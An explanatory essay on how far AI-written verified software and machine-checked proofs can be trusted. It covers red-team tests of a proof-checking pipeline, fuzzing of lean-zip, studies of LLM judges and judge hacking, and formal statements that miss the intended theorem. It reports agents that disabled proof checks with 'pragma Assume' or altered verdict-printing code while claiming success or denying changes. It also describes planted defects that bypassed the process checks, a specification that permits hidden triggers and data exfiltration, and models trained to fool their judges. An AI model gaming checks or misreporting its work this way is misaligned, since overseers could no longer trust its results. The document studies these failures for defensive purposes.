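The fourth review found the most serious fault. A reviewer wrote a file containing a strange symbol name that the validator and the certificate checker split up differently. The two programs therefore checked slightly different problems, and together they accepted a false result as both validated and certified. The agents made both programs split text the same way, then compared them on a million random inputs and a million altered ones and found no disagreement. The reviewers were also agents, mostly running on the same model as the agents that wrote the software, so they may have missed some of the same errors.

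The proof of an early checker covered its decision but not the message it printed. Swapping two lines made the program print "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate, and Verus still accepted the program. The agents extended the proof to cover which message the program chooses, but no proof covers the few lines that display it.

### Planting defects on purpose

Philipp then tested the whole system by attacking it. Philipp first planned to have agents deceive the agent that approves finished work, but the models' safety training made them refuse or stop. Before that happened, one agent had altered the code that prints the verdict, but it stated in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp switched to a fixed list of defects and ran each one through the real checks.

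| Planted defect | Number | Passed at first | Passed after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False LRAT certificate | 5 | 0 | |
| Wrong translation into a question for z3 | 39 | 0 | |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden command to skip a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that can never fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Altered code for printing the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

None of the 44 attacks on the LRAT checker and the validator succeeded, but 14 of the 17 attacks on the process around them did. For example, an agent couldn't change a frozen specification in a text editor but could change it with a one-line shell command. The tool that looks for skipped proofs read one line at a time, so it missed a command that ran over two lines. One useless test compared a file with itself. Altered printing code let anyone who set a certain system variable make the checker print "VERIFIED" for a certificate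 it had rejected.

The repairs stop every attack on the list, but the agents had that list when they wrote them. The protective tools also run under the same user account as the agents, so a cheating agent could still use a Python script to change both a protected file and the stored fingerprint meant to reveal the change.

An agent can get around such a barrier without being dishonest. After a tool blocked the deletion of some files left over from the attacks, the agent coordinating the project tried a lower-level command that the tool didn't cover. The agent was only trying to clean up, and a separate permission system stopped the command.

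### Misbehaviour that the specification permits

The hardest case in Philipp's attack list needs no flaw in any tool. The frozen LRAT specification requires only that if the checker accepts a certificate, the formula is unsatisfiable. A checker can meet this requirement even if it rejects everything, works normally until a certain number appears in the formula and then rejects valid certificates, or secretly copies its input to where an attacker can read it.

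A kernel would correctly accept the soundness proof of any of these programs, and the tool that looks for skipped proofs would find none. The only tests of whether the checker accepts what it should are 14 worked examples and the benchmarks, and a hidden trigger could avoid all of them. Philipp didn't build such a program, but the argument depends only on the wording of the theorem and a list of what each test covers.

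None of this makes a false result pass as checked, so shrinking the trusted core doesn't help, and the specification has to be stronger instead. A theorem that the checker accepts every valid certificate would rule out the hidden refusals. Ruling out copying the input would need a separate argument, because a theorem about verdicts doesn't restrict what else the program does. Each addition gives people more to read, and somebody has to think of a misbehaviour before forbidding it.

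### Cryptography in Ada

In an earlier project, from July 2026, the agents more often got around the checks. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had them write security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that is suited to verification. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8. The software included encryption routines, secure network connections and a messaging client. SPARK's verifier proved 49,280 *obligations*, which are individual claims such as "this position lies inside the array". About a tenth concern a data structure that a person wrote.

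The number of obligations doesn't indicate how much the proofs establish. For the standard hash functions and the AES cipher, the proofs show that the code computes the right function. For the network protocols and the encryption schemes meant to resist quantum computers, they show only that the program never overflows a number, reads outside an array or uses a value it hasn't set, so it could still compute the wrong result.

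The proofs missed a mistake at least twice. In one case, the agent's code for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest of the scheme's several sizes. The code met all the proof obligations and passed the standard test cases for that size. The test cases for the larger sizes revealed the mistake.

The other mistake was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both sides compute their encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. When the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the connection appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed. No specification mentioned the order, so no proof checked it. Testing the program against a copy of itself would also have missed the mistake, because both copies would have computed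 the same keys.

The agent also avoided proofs it couldn't complete. While working on another encryption scheme, it inserted the command `pragma Assume`, which makes the verifier take a claim for granted, and reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. The agent then began excluding pieces of code from verification. Banning this completely isn't practical, because some code, such as the networking code, has to stay outside SPARK. AdaCore, the company that develops SPARK, described a similar case on its blog, in which an agent couldn't prove much and filled the code with notes declaring the failed checks justified.

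In the July project, only written instructions and human supervision guarded against such shortcuts. The later project's trust manifest replaces some of that supervision with a program. The July project also trusted the solvers' answers, which the later one no longer does for certified questions.

Philipp estimates that supervising this kind of verification now takes 20 to 40 times less time than doing it by hand. The estimate comes from one comparison of about six hours spent supervising the agent on FrodoKEM with six weeks of work by a junior developer.

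### A compression program in Lean

lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a data compression library used in many other programs. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura describes how Claude wrote and verified it with little human guidance, in an experiment by Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. De Moura expects a person would have removed the size limit, which Claude chose because it was enough to finish the proof.

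The theorem doesn't show that lean-zip compresses anything, since two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. It also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, not the specially crafted files an attacker would send. Claude's version passed zlib's existing tests, which is some evidence that it follows the file format.

The 105 million test runs mentioned earlier were an attack of this kind. According to kirancodes, who set them up, a Claude agent received the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it wouldn't give up after learning that the program was verified. Over about 19 hours it ran 16 *fuzzers*, programs that feed in altered files and watch for crashes. They found no memory fault in the verified code. Little of this result is due to the theorem about compression, because Lean's design already prevents most such faults. The agent also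 attributed the result mainly to the language.

The one memory fault was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, calculated in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps to zero at 2⁶⁴. A 156-byte file listed the size of its data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Adding 24 gave 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed far more data to be written there. The fault could have affected any Lean program that read from a file. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records a repair on 14 April that makes the runtime report that it is out of memory instead.

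The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, about which the agents had proved nothing. The reader didn't check a file's stated size against its real size, so a tiny file could make the program request more memory than any computer has and crash.

### Repairs to existing code and programs for graphics processors

People usually ask for a change to existing software in a few informal sentences, so somebody has to write the specification first. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model does this on 500 real bug reports and requests. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a change that passed the hidden tests in 85.0% of cases. The change also passed an audit in only 58.2% of the 500 cases. In the audit, other models looked for inputs where the change behaved differently from the known correct one. The audit rejected 134 of the changes that had passed the tests, almost a third.

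When the model received a correct formal specification, its success rate on the tests rose to about 95%. Writing its own specification didn't help, and the rate stayed between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verifier. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. The faulty ones usually covered only some of the functions involved in a repair. Language models did the auditing, so these figures are estimates. The guarantee also depends on unproved assumptions about the surrounding code, and on the verified version of a change matching the Python code that runs.

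*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem where a specification already exists. It verifies short programs for graphics processors against a simpler version of the same calculation. Agents write the proofs and Lean checks them. People still have to trust a model of the processor, which the researchers tested on real hardware, and a formal version of the simpler calculation, which was written by an agent and is covered by tests. Most of this is the same for every program.

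LARK rejected all 42 programs in which the researchers had planted a mistake. It verified nine of ten programs adapted from widely used AI software. In the tenth, it found that one thread could read a memory cell while another was writing to it. The program discards the value it reads, so ordinary tests would not detect the error.

These proofs treat numbers as exact. In exact arithmetic, (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ is 1, but a processor using ordinary floating-point numbers gets 0 because it rounds the first sum. LARK's theorems don't cover rounding errors, and the researchers test for them separately. For nine of the ten programs, the proofs apply to versions that the researchers had to simplify in ways that could change the results, for example by treating a 64-bit number as a 32-bit one.

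### Earlier studies of verified software

Faults in verified software tended to lie outside the proved parts long before AI wrote proofs. kirancodes compares lean-zip with CompCert, a C compiler whose main stages have a machine-checked proof. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested eleven C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. Every compiler produced wrong results, but CompCert's faults were all outside the proved stages. One fault came from its formal description of a processor, which omitted a limit on the size of numbers inside instructions.

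In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were in the code connecting the proved part to the network and the disk, the rest were in specifications and verification tools, and none were in the proved protocols.

Human experts wrote those systems, and the weak points were much the same as in lean-zip and Philipp's projects. An AI agent can also disable the check without saying so and then claim success, a problem the older studies didn't report.

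### How often do such faults occur?

None of these projects can show how often such episodes happen. Philipp describes the episodes as evidence of what happened, not of how often it happens. Four of the six reviews failed, but the reviews weren't independent samples, so they don't establish a failure rate of two in three. Each examined a definition that the agents had already repaired, and Philipp stopped when the definition was good enough to freeze. With a stricter reviewer, there might have been nine reviews and seven failures.

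The number of faults found also depends on how hard people look. The fuzzers ran on lean-zip for less than a day, and a longer search might have found more. Teams also choose which projects to write about, and they rarely publish papers on abandoned ones.

To measure how often AI-verified programs fail, researchers would have to pick many of them before knowing anything about their faults, and search each one equally hard for faults. SWE-Proof comes closest, because it gave one model 500 tasks from an existing list. But it measures how often the model's repairs and specifications are wrong, not how often a program fails in use after a sound checker has accepted its proof.

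## Experiments on models judging their own work

Most of what AI models write never goes through a proof checker. If anything checks it, the checker is usually a language model, often the one that wrote it. This judge is then part of the trusted core, and only experiments can show how reliable it is.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the models they tested couldn't tell whether their own reasoning was right. They had GPT-4 answer 200 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K test set, review its answers, and answer again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, then to 89.0% after a second review. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the true answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-4 reached 97.5%. Huang and colleagues also tested debate between copies of a model.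 A debate that used nine responses got 83.0% of the problems right, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine separate responses.

### What newer models do when asked to reconsider

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) repeated the experiment with 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

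Whether a review helps depends partly on how accurate the model was to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K because it corrected 35% of its wrong answers, although it also made 19% of its right answers wrong. A model that started at 95% with the same two rates would gain about 2 points and lose about 18.

Whether self-correction helps also depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logical formulas and asked for values that satisfy every clause. A model can check its answer to this problem just by substituting the values and looking for a false clause. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% after one revision, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. It changed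 a wrong answer to a right one on 10.6% of the questions and a right answer to a wrong one on 9.3%.

Models can also catch mistakes before they finish an answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of several open models, and the models often corrected the errors in the same response. The 2023 finding is no longer true of models in general, but rechecking an answer is still unreliable on questions where the model has no definite test to apply.

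### Is judging easier than producing?

According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), most studies find that models judge answers better than they produce them. One might expect this, since checking an answer can be easier than finding it, just as multiplying 83 by 97 is easier than factoring 8,051. The paper also cites an exception from software testing, where models were better at writing the expected result of a test than at recognizing which expected results were right. *The Future of Facts* (2026) mentions earlier work that found no advantage for judging on a set of factual questions. That makes sense, because a model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed has little to check a proposed date against.

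In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used 37 models and nine sets of problems to measure how much accuracy a model could gain by retrying until a judge accepts its answer. For example, if a model solves 60% of the problems and 75% of the answers the judge accepts are right, the gain is up to 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when the judge came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

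One possible reason is that recent reasoning models already check themselves as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models but only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Another round of checking by the same model may therefore catch few additional errors.

A judge can also have high accuracy and still be useless for deciding which proofs to trust. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 judged 48 attempted proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 US olympiad. All 48 contained serious errors. GPT-5 rejected 41 of them, an accuracy of about 85%, but the seven it accepted were all wrong. Taking the majority of five judgments didn't fix this, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution to compare with.

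### Do models favour their own text?

A model that prefers its own answer to another model's may be biased, or its answer may simply be better. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by looking only at cases where the model's own answer is wrong. But a question that was too hard for the model to answer may also be too hard for it to judge, and then it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance.

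*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added the missing control by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asking the judge to choose again. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout had given its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%. Subtracting the probability it gave to other models' wrong answers left only 6.5 percentage points. Across four earlier studies reproduced in the paper, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

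Some models favour other models' answers over their own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models by having them compare their own answers with others of about the same quality. Eight favoured their own, nine favoured the others', and three showed almost no preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently chose its own answer in 19% of the pairs, compared with 42% for a similar answer when both answers came from other models. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, the figures were 74% and 43%. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which answers were equally good, so a preference shared by those two could look like a bias in the model being tested.

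Models also favor answers from their own model family, though less strongly than they favor their own. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four open model families, and no judge saw its own text. An answer got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the others. Much of this preference seems to come from familiarity, since it shrank by 61% once the researchers accounted for how predictable the judge found each text. The order of the answers affected far more verdicts. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases.

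### Ten judges with one blind spot

As with proof checkers, replacing one unreliable judge with ten helps much less when the ten share faults. Suppose ten judges receive 1,000 answers, 500 right and 500 wrong, and each judge accepts all the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones.

If the judges err independently, the chance that all ten accept a particular wrong answer is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so a unanimous verdict would almost certainly be correct.

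Now suppose that 50 of the wrong answers rest on a misconception that all ten judges share, and that each judge's other 50 errors fall at random among the remaining 450. A single judge accepts 600 answers, of which 500, or 83%, are right. All ten judges accept the 500 right answers and the 50 that rest on the shared misconception, but almost no others, so about 91% of the answers they accept unanimously are right. Adding another ninety judges would leave that figure at about 91%.

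Statisticians express this loss as a number of *effective votes*, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In the example, the correlation on wrong answers is 4/9, so the ten judges are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 4) = 2 independent ones.

Real panels behave much like the example. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. (The match with the example is a coincidence.) The people disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings.

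More accurate models still make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models did so more often. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. By the formula, these three judges are worth about 1.4 independent votes. For two copies of a smaller model that differed only in the random seed used in training, the correlation was 0.36 to 0.39.

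A panel with few effective votes can still be accurate. The three leading models were each right 91–93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, the best result of any panel in that comparison. But once one of them has answered, the other two add little information. A weak panel can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

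### Training a model to find faults

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to make the judge itself better. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a system that writes and judges proofs in ordinary mathematical language, with no formal checker. They trained it in stages:

1. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor gaps and 0 for a fatal flaw. The researchers trained a *verifier* to list a proof's faults and predict its score.
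2. The verifier could earn full reward for the right score while inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, using experts' ratings of the verifier's reports, to test whether the faults were real.
3. They trained a *generator* to write a proof and then assess it. The quality of the proof counted for 0.76 of the reward and the quality of the assessment for 0.24.

The reward in the third stage favors accurate self-assessment. A worthless proof scores 0 if the generator rates it as perfect, but up to 0.24 if the generator rates it as worthless. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. Without such training, the generator tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

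For the hardest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Human experts gave its solutions 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. The system also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

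The experts' grades are good evidence that a trained judge can guide a model to correct proofs. They don't show how often a wrong proof would pass all 64 checks, because the two competitions contain only 18 problems and the 64 checks come from one model. The system's own verdicts also replaced the human scores entirely in the last two rounds of training, though spot checks found that they agreed well with the experts' verdicts.

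### Training against the judge

A judge's measured accuracy applies to answers like those in the test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with people on 80% of the 15 cases its developers had used to tune it but only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Training a model to score well with the judge changes the answers much more than going from those 15 cases to the full set.

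Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model answer GSM8K problems without showing its reasoning, judge its own answers, and learn from the verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A panel of three model families that all had to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of favourable verdicts, the acceptance rate didn't outpace accuracy.

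Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, kept the judge fixed and trained a separate model against it. These are the results for a model with half a billion parameters:

| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers right, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
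| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Larger judges in the same family were harder to fool, but even the largest Qwen judge accepted a solution from a slightly bigger model that gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 in its last line. The rest of the solution was correct. Rewarding correct answers produced no clear gain for the model in the table, but it raised the bigger model's accuracy by about 5 points, so the training method could work with a better reward. All these models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and the figures may not apply to leading models.

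Zhou also found that when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt merely told it to recompute. But this method works only on problems that the judge can solve itself, so it would not benefit even if judging an answer were easier than producing one.

The guarantee of a sound proof checker, such as the verifier for Amit and colleagues' self-proving model, covers every input instead of a sample. A higher acceptance rate therefore means more valid proofs, even if a model makes a million attempts to cheat. If a model learns to exploit a soundness bug, developers can fix the bug and recheck the stored proofs, but nobody has a comparable way to show that a language model no longer has a blind spot.

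### Questions that no kernel can take

People who use model judges can answer that this comparison is irrelevant because a kernel can't check whether an explanation is clear, a summary is fair, or an argument in English is sound. For most such questions, the alternative to a model judge is a person, who is slow and expensive, or no judgment at all. Scoring answers against a written list of criteria lets developers train models on open-ended tasks, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, though the judge's biases then become part of the reward.

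Judges are also useful when they only have to rank answers. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built a grader using 435 solutions that experts had rated from 0 to 7. When the grader chose the best of 16 proofs, its choices averaged 4.14 points. A judge that only marked proofs right or wrong averaged 2.48, and perfect choices by people would have averaged 4.62.

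Accepting a proof unread requires a judge that rarely passes flawed proofs. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models judge proofs, giving them a correct proof and a marking scheme for each problem. Of the proofs that all three models passed, human graders had failed about one in seven. For an open problem, the judges would have no correct proof to compare with.

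Informal judges can also examine what a formal checker assumes. In Philipp's project, for example, the agents that reviewed definitions found faults that the formal checks had missed.

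## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone translating it into Lean might write:

```
∀ (a b c n : ℕ), 2 < n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is greater than 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ doesn't equal cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an equivalent line in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), his blog post on what people can conclude when Lean accepts a proof.

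Anyone who tried to prove this line would soon discover the mistake, since a consistent theory can't prove a statement that has a counterexample. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous, because they make it easier to prove. If the line excluded zero but covered only values of n that are multiples of 4, a short argument that Fermat found would prove it, and every kernel would correctly accept the proof.

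### Lean code that proves something else

Of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 290 came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of these, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims a full proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive, but it isn't the conjecture.

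OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formal proofs were complete. Gaps like these are the easiest to find, so we can't tell from the figure of 38 how many of the other 250 or so statements differ from the papers in subtler ways. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared all the statements with the papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

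DeMillo and Lipton count claims of full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in the release. They argue that so many papers use up the limited attention mathematicians can give to new results. Lean code reduces the demand on that attention, because a mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can skip a checked proof, but somebody still has to compare each formal statement with the paper.

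### How much there is to read

A formal statement can be a few lines long and still take weeks to read, because the reader must also read every definition it depends on. One example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them all, as eighteen infinite families and 26 exceptions called *sporadic groups*. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean proof about 43.1 million lines long.

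Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups, so the definitions come from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The file with the final statement imports more than 250,000 lines of that library, and Buzzard estimates that the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

| Theorem | Lines of formal proof | Lines behind the statement, beyond Mathlib |
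|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 1 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 |
| Hodge conjecture | None, still unproved | More than 10,000 |

Reading 5,600 lines at one line a minute would take about 93 hours, and reading 43.1 million would take some 360 years of full-time work. The kernel therefore saves nearly all the reading. But most people won't spend even 93 hours, and a line that defines a sporadic group may take an expert far longer than a minute. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

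He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described some other group, the Monster would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and the agents couldn't have proved it.

This reasoning detects only mistakes that leave something off the list. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) gives the theorem as the claim that every finite simple group is on the list. An extra entry that didn't belong wouldn't make the theorem false. If one definition were so loose that every finite group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivial to prove.

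### Thirteen million lines under one

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how Claude agents took 11 days in August 2026 to write a proof five times the size of Mathlib. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The comparator tool confirmed that this statement matches the one already in Mathlib. To know what the agents proved, a person has to read that line and know how Lean defines natural numbers and powers.

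Repeating the check is much harder than reading the statement. Buzzard tried to compile the code in a sandbox on his own computer, but ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. Few people have such a machine, so most have to rely on someone else's report that Lean accepted the proof.

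The proof contains 29,511 theorems, but nobody has to read the others to trust the last one. The agents usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, and caught several false ones early. This saved effort, but soundness didn't depend on it. Someone who wants to use an intermediate theorem elsewhere does have to read its statement. The agents proved some famous results, such as Ribet's theorem, only in the special cases the argument needed, so a theorem's name isn't a reliable guide to what it covers.

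### A Goldbach conjecture with an easy proof

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version of it. For even n ≥ 6, the real claim requires odd primes p and q with p + q = n, but the misleading version replaces that equation with (p + q) − n = 0.

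The two conditions are the same in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the second condition for every n in the range, and they are all the proof has to supply.

Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers and found that 3 + 3 gave the wrong total for all of them except 6. This count was predictable, but it shows how far the formal statement is from the intended one. The file uses the standard definitions of primes and subtraction, adds no axioms and skips no steps. Comparator would have rejected the proof if the protected statement had been p + q = n. Because the mismatch was deliberate, the experiment gives no estimate of how often such mistakes occur by accident.

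Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, gives even smaller examples. Two files "prove" that 2 + 2 = 5. One uses a number system whose only member is 0, so both sides equal 0. The other redefines the plus sign to add an extra 1. A third file proves that 1 is prime by omitting the requirement that a prime be at least 2. Two kernels accepted all three files. Unlike an extra axiom or a missing proof step, a wrong definition doesn't show up in Lean's list of axioms.

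### When the formal proof and the written proof differ

An AI company may publish a written proof for people together with a Lean proof for the kernel. Someone then has to check both whether the formal theorem has the intended meaning and whether the formal proof follows the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) is mainly about the second check.

One of their examples is the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT-6 a false proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked the model to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0 this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. The model silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a Lean proof that the kernel accepted. The theorem is true, but the written argument is still wrong.

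Bastounis and colleagues found less obvious mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that a smooth flow can *blow up*, or break down after a finite time, and released a paper and a Lean proof. Hales lists Navier–Stokes blow-up with an outside force among the theorems that have formal proofs.

One lemma in the paper concerns an equation with a known input function and an unknown solution. It bounds the solution and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires m + 5 derivatives of the input to reach the same conclusion. It requires the extra derivative because its proof sums a series whose terms shrink as an inverse fourth power, while the terms in the paper's series shrink as an inverse cube. The Lean version of a second result, an estimate involving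 pressure, has an extra quantity in its bound and uses a different argument.

Neither mismatch casts doubt on the formal theorem. The Lean proof derives blow-up from its own estimates, and Bastounis and colleagues agree that the code establishes the theorem. They argue that the code does not guarantee the lemma as the paper states it, so mathematicians who want to reuse that lemma need to referee it in the usual way. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

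A formal proof sometimes has to differ from the written one because the written one contains an error. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A faithful translation of the published argument would have failed to compile, so the Lean proof takes a different route.

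### Is faithful translation harder than any computation?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can reliably translate ordinary mathematical language into Lean, and that the task is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument uses an imaginary textbook that makes a trivial claim about a number that may not exist:

1. The author picks an equation with whole-number coefficients that contains a number n and several unknowns. An example is x + y − n = 0, with unknowns x and y.
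2. The author defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, and sets r = 1/(N + 1).
3. The author remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra in step 3 is correct for any number r. But in the example, x = n and y = 0 solve the equation for every n, so neither N nor r exists. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. A careless one can still produce a version that Lean accepts, because the usual Lean function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. N is then 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1.

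To know when to refuse, the translator has to determine whether N exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that once equations may have nine or more unknowns, no program can do this for all of them, even with an oracle for the halting problem, which would tell it whether any given program ever stops. To show that a particular n works, one has to rule out infinitely many possible solutions, and to show that N doesn't exist, one has to account for infinitely many values of n. The problem is harder still when the definition of N alternates more times between "for some" and "for all".

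The phrase "any computational problem" has a technical meaning here. Bastounis and colleagues rank problems by how many nested limits an algorithm must take to solve them. The halting problem needs one. An algorithm can run the program for longer and longer, answering "never stops" until the program stops. The answer eventually becomes correct and stays correct, but an observer can't always tell when it has become correct. The textbook problem needs two limits, and its harder versions need three, four and so on. No fixed number of limits would be enough for a translator that handled all of them.

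The theorem is about a translator that responds correctly to every text, so it has much less bearing on one short statement that an expert reads. No program can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, yet the warehouse robot had a three-line proof of safety. Similarly, the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem involves only natural numbers, powers and an inequality, and an expert can check each of these without deciding whether arbitrary equations have solutions. An expert can also answer "I can't tell", which the theorem's translator is not allowed to do.

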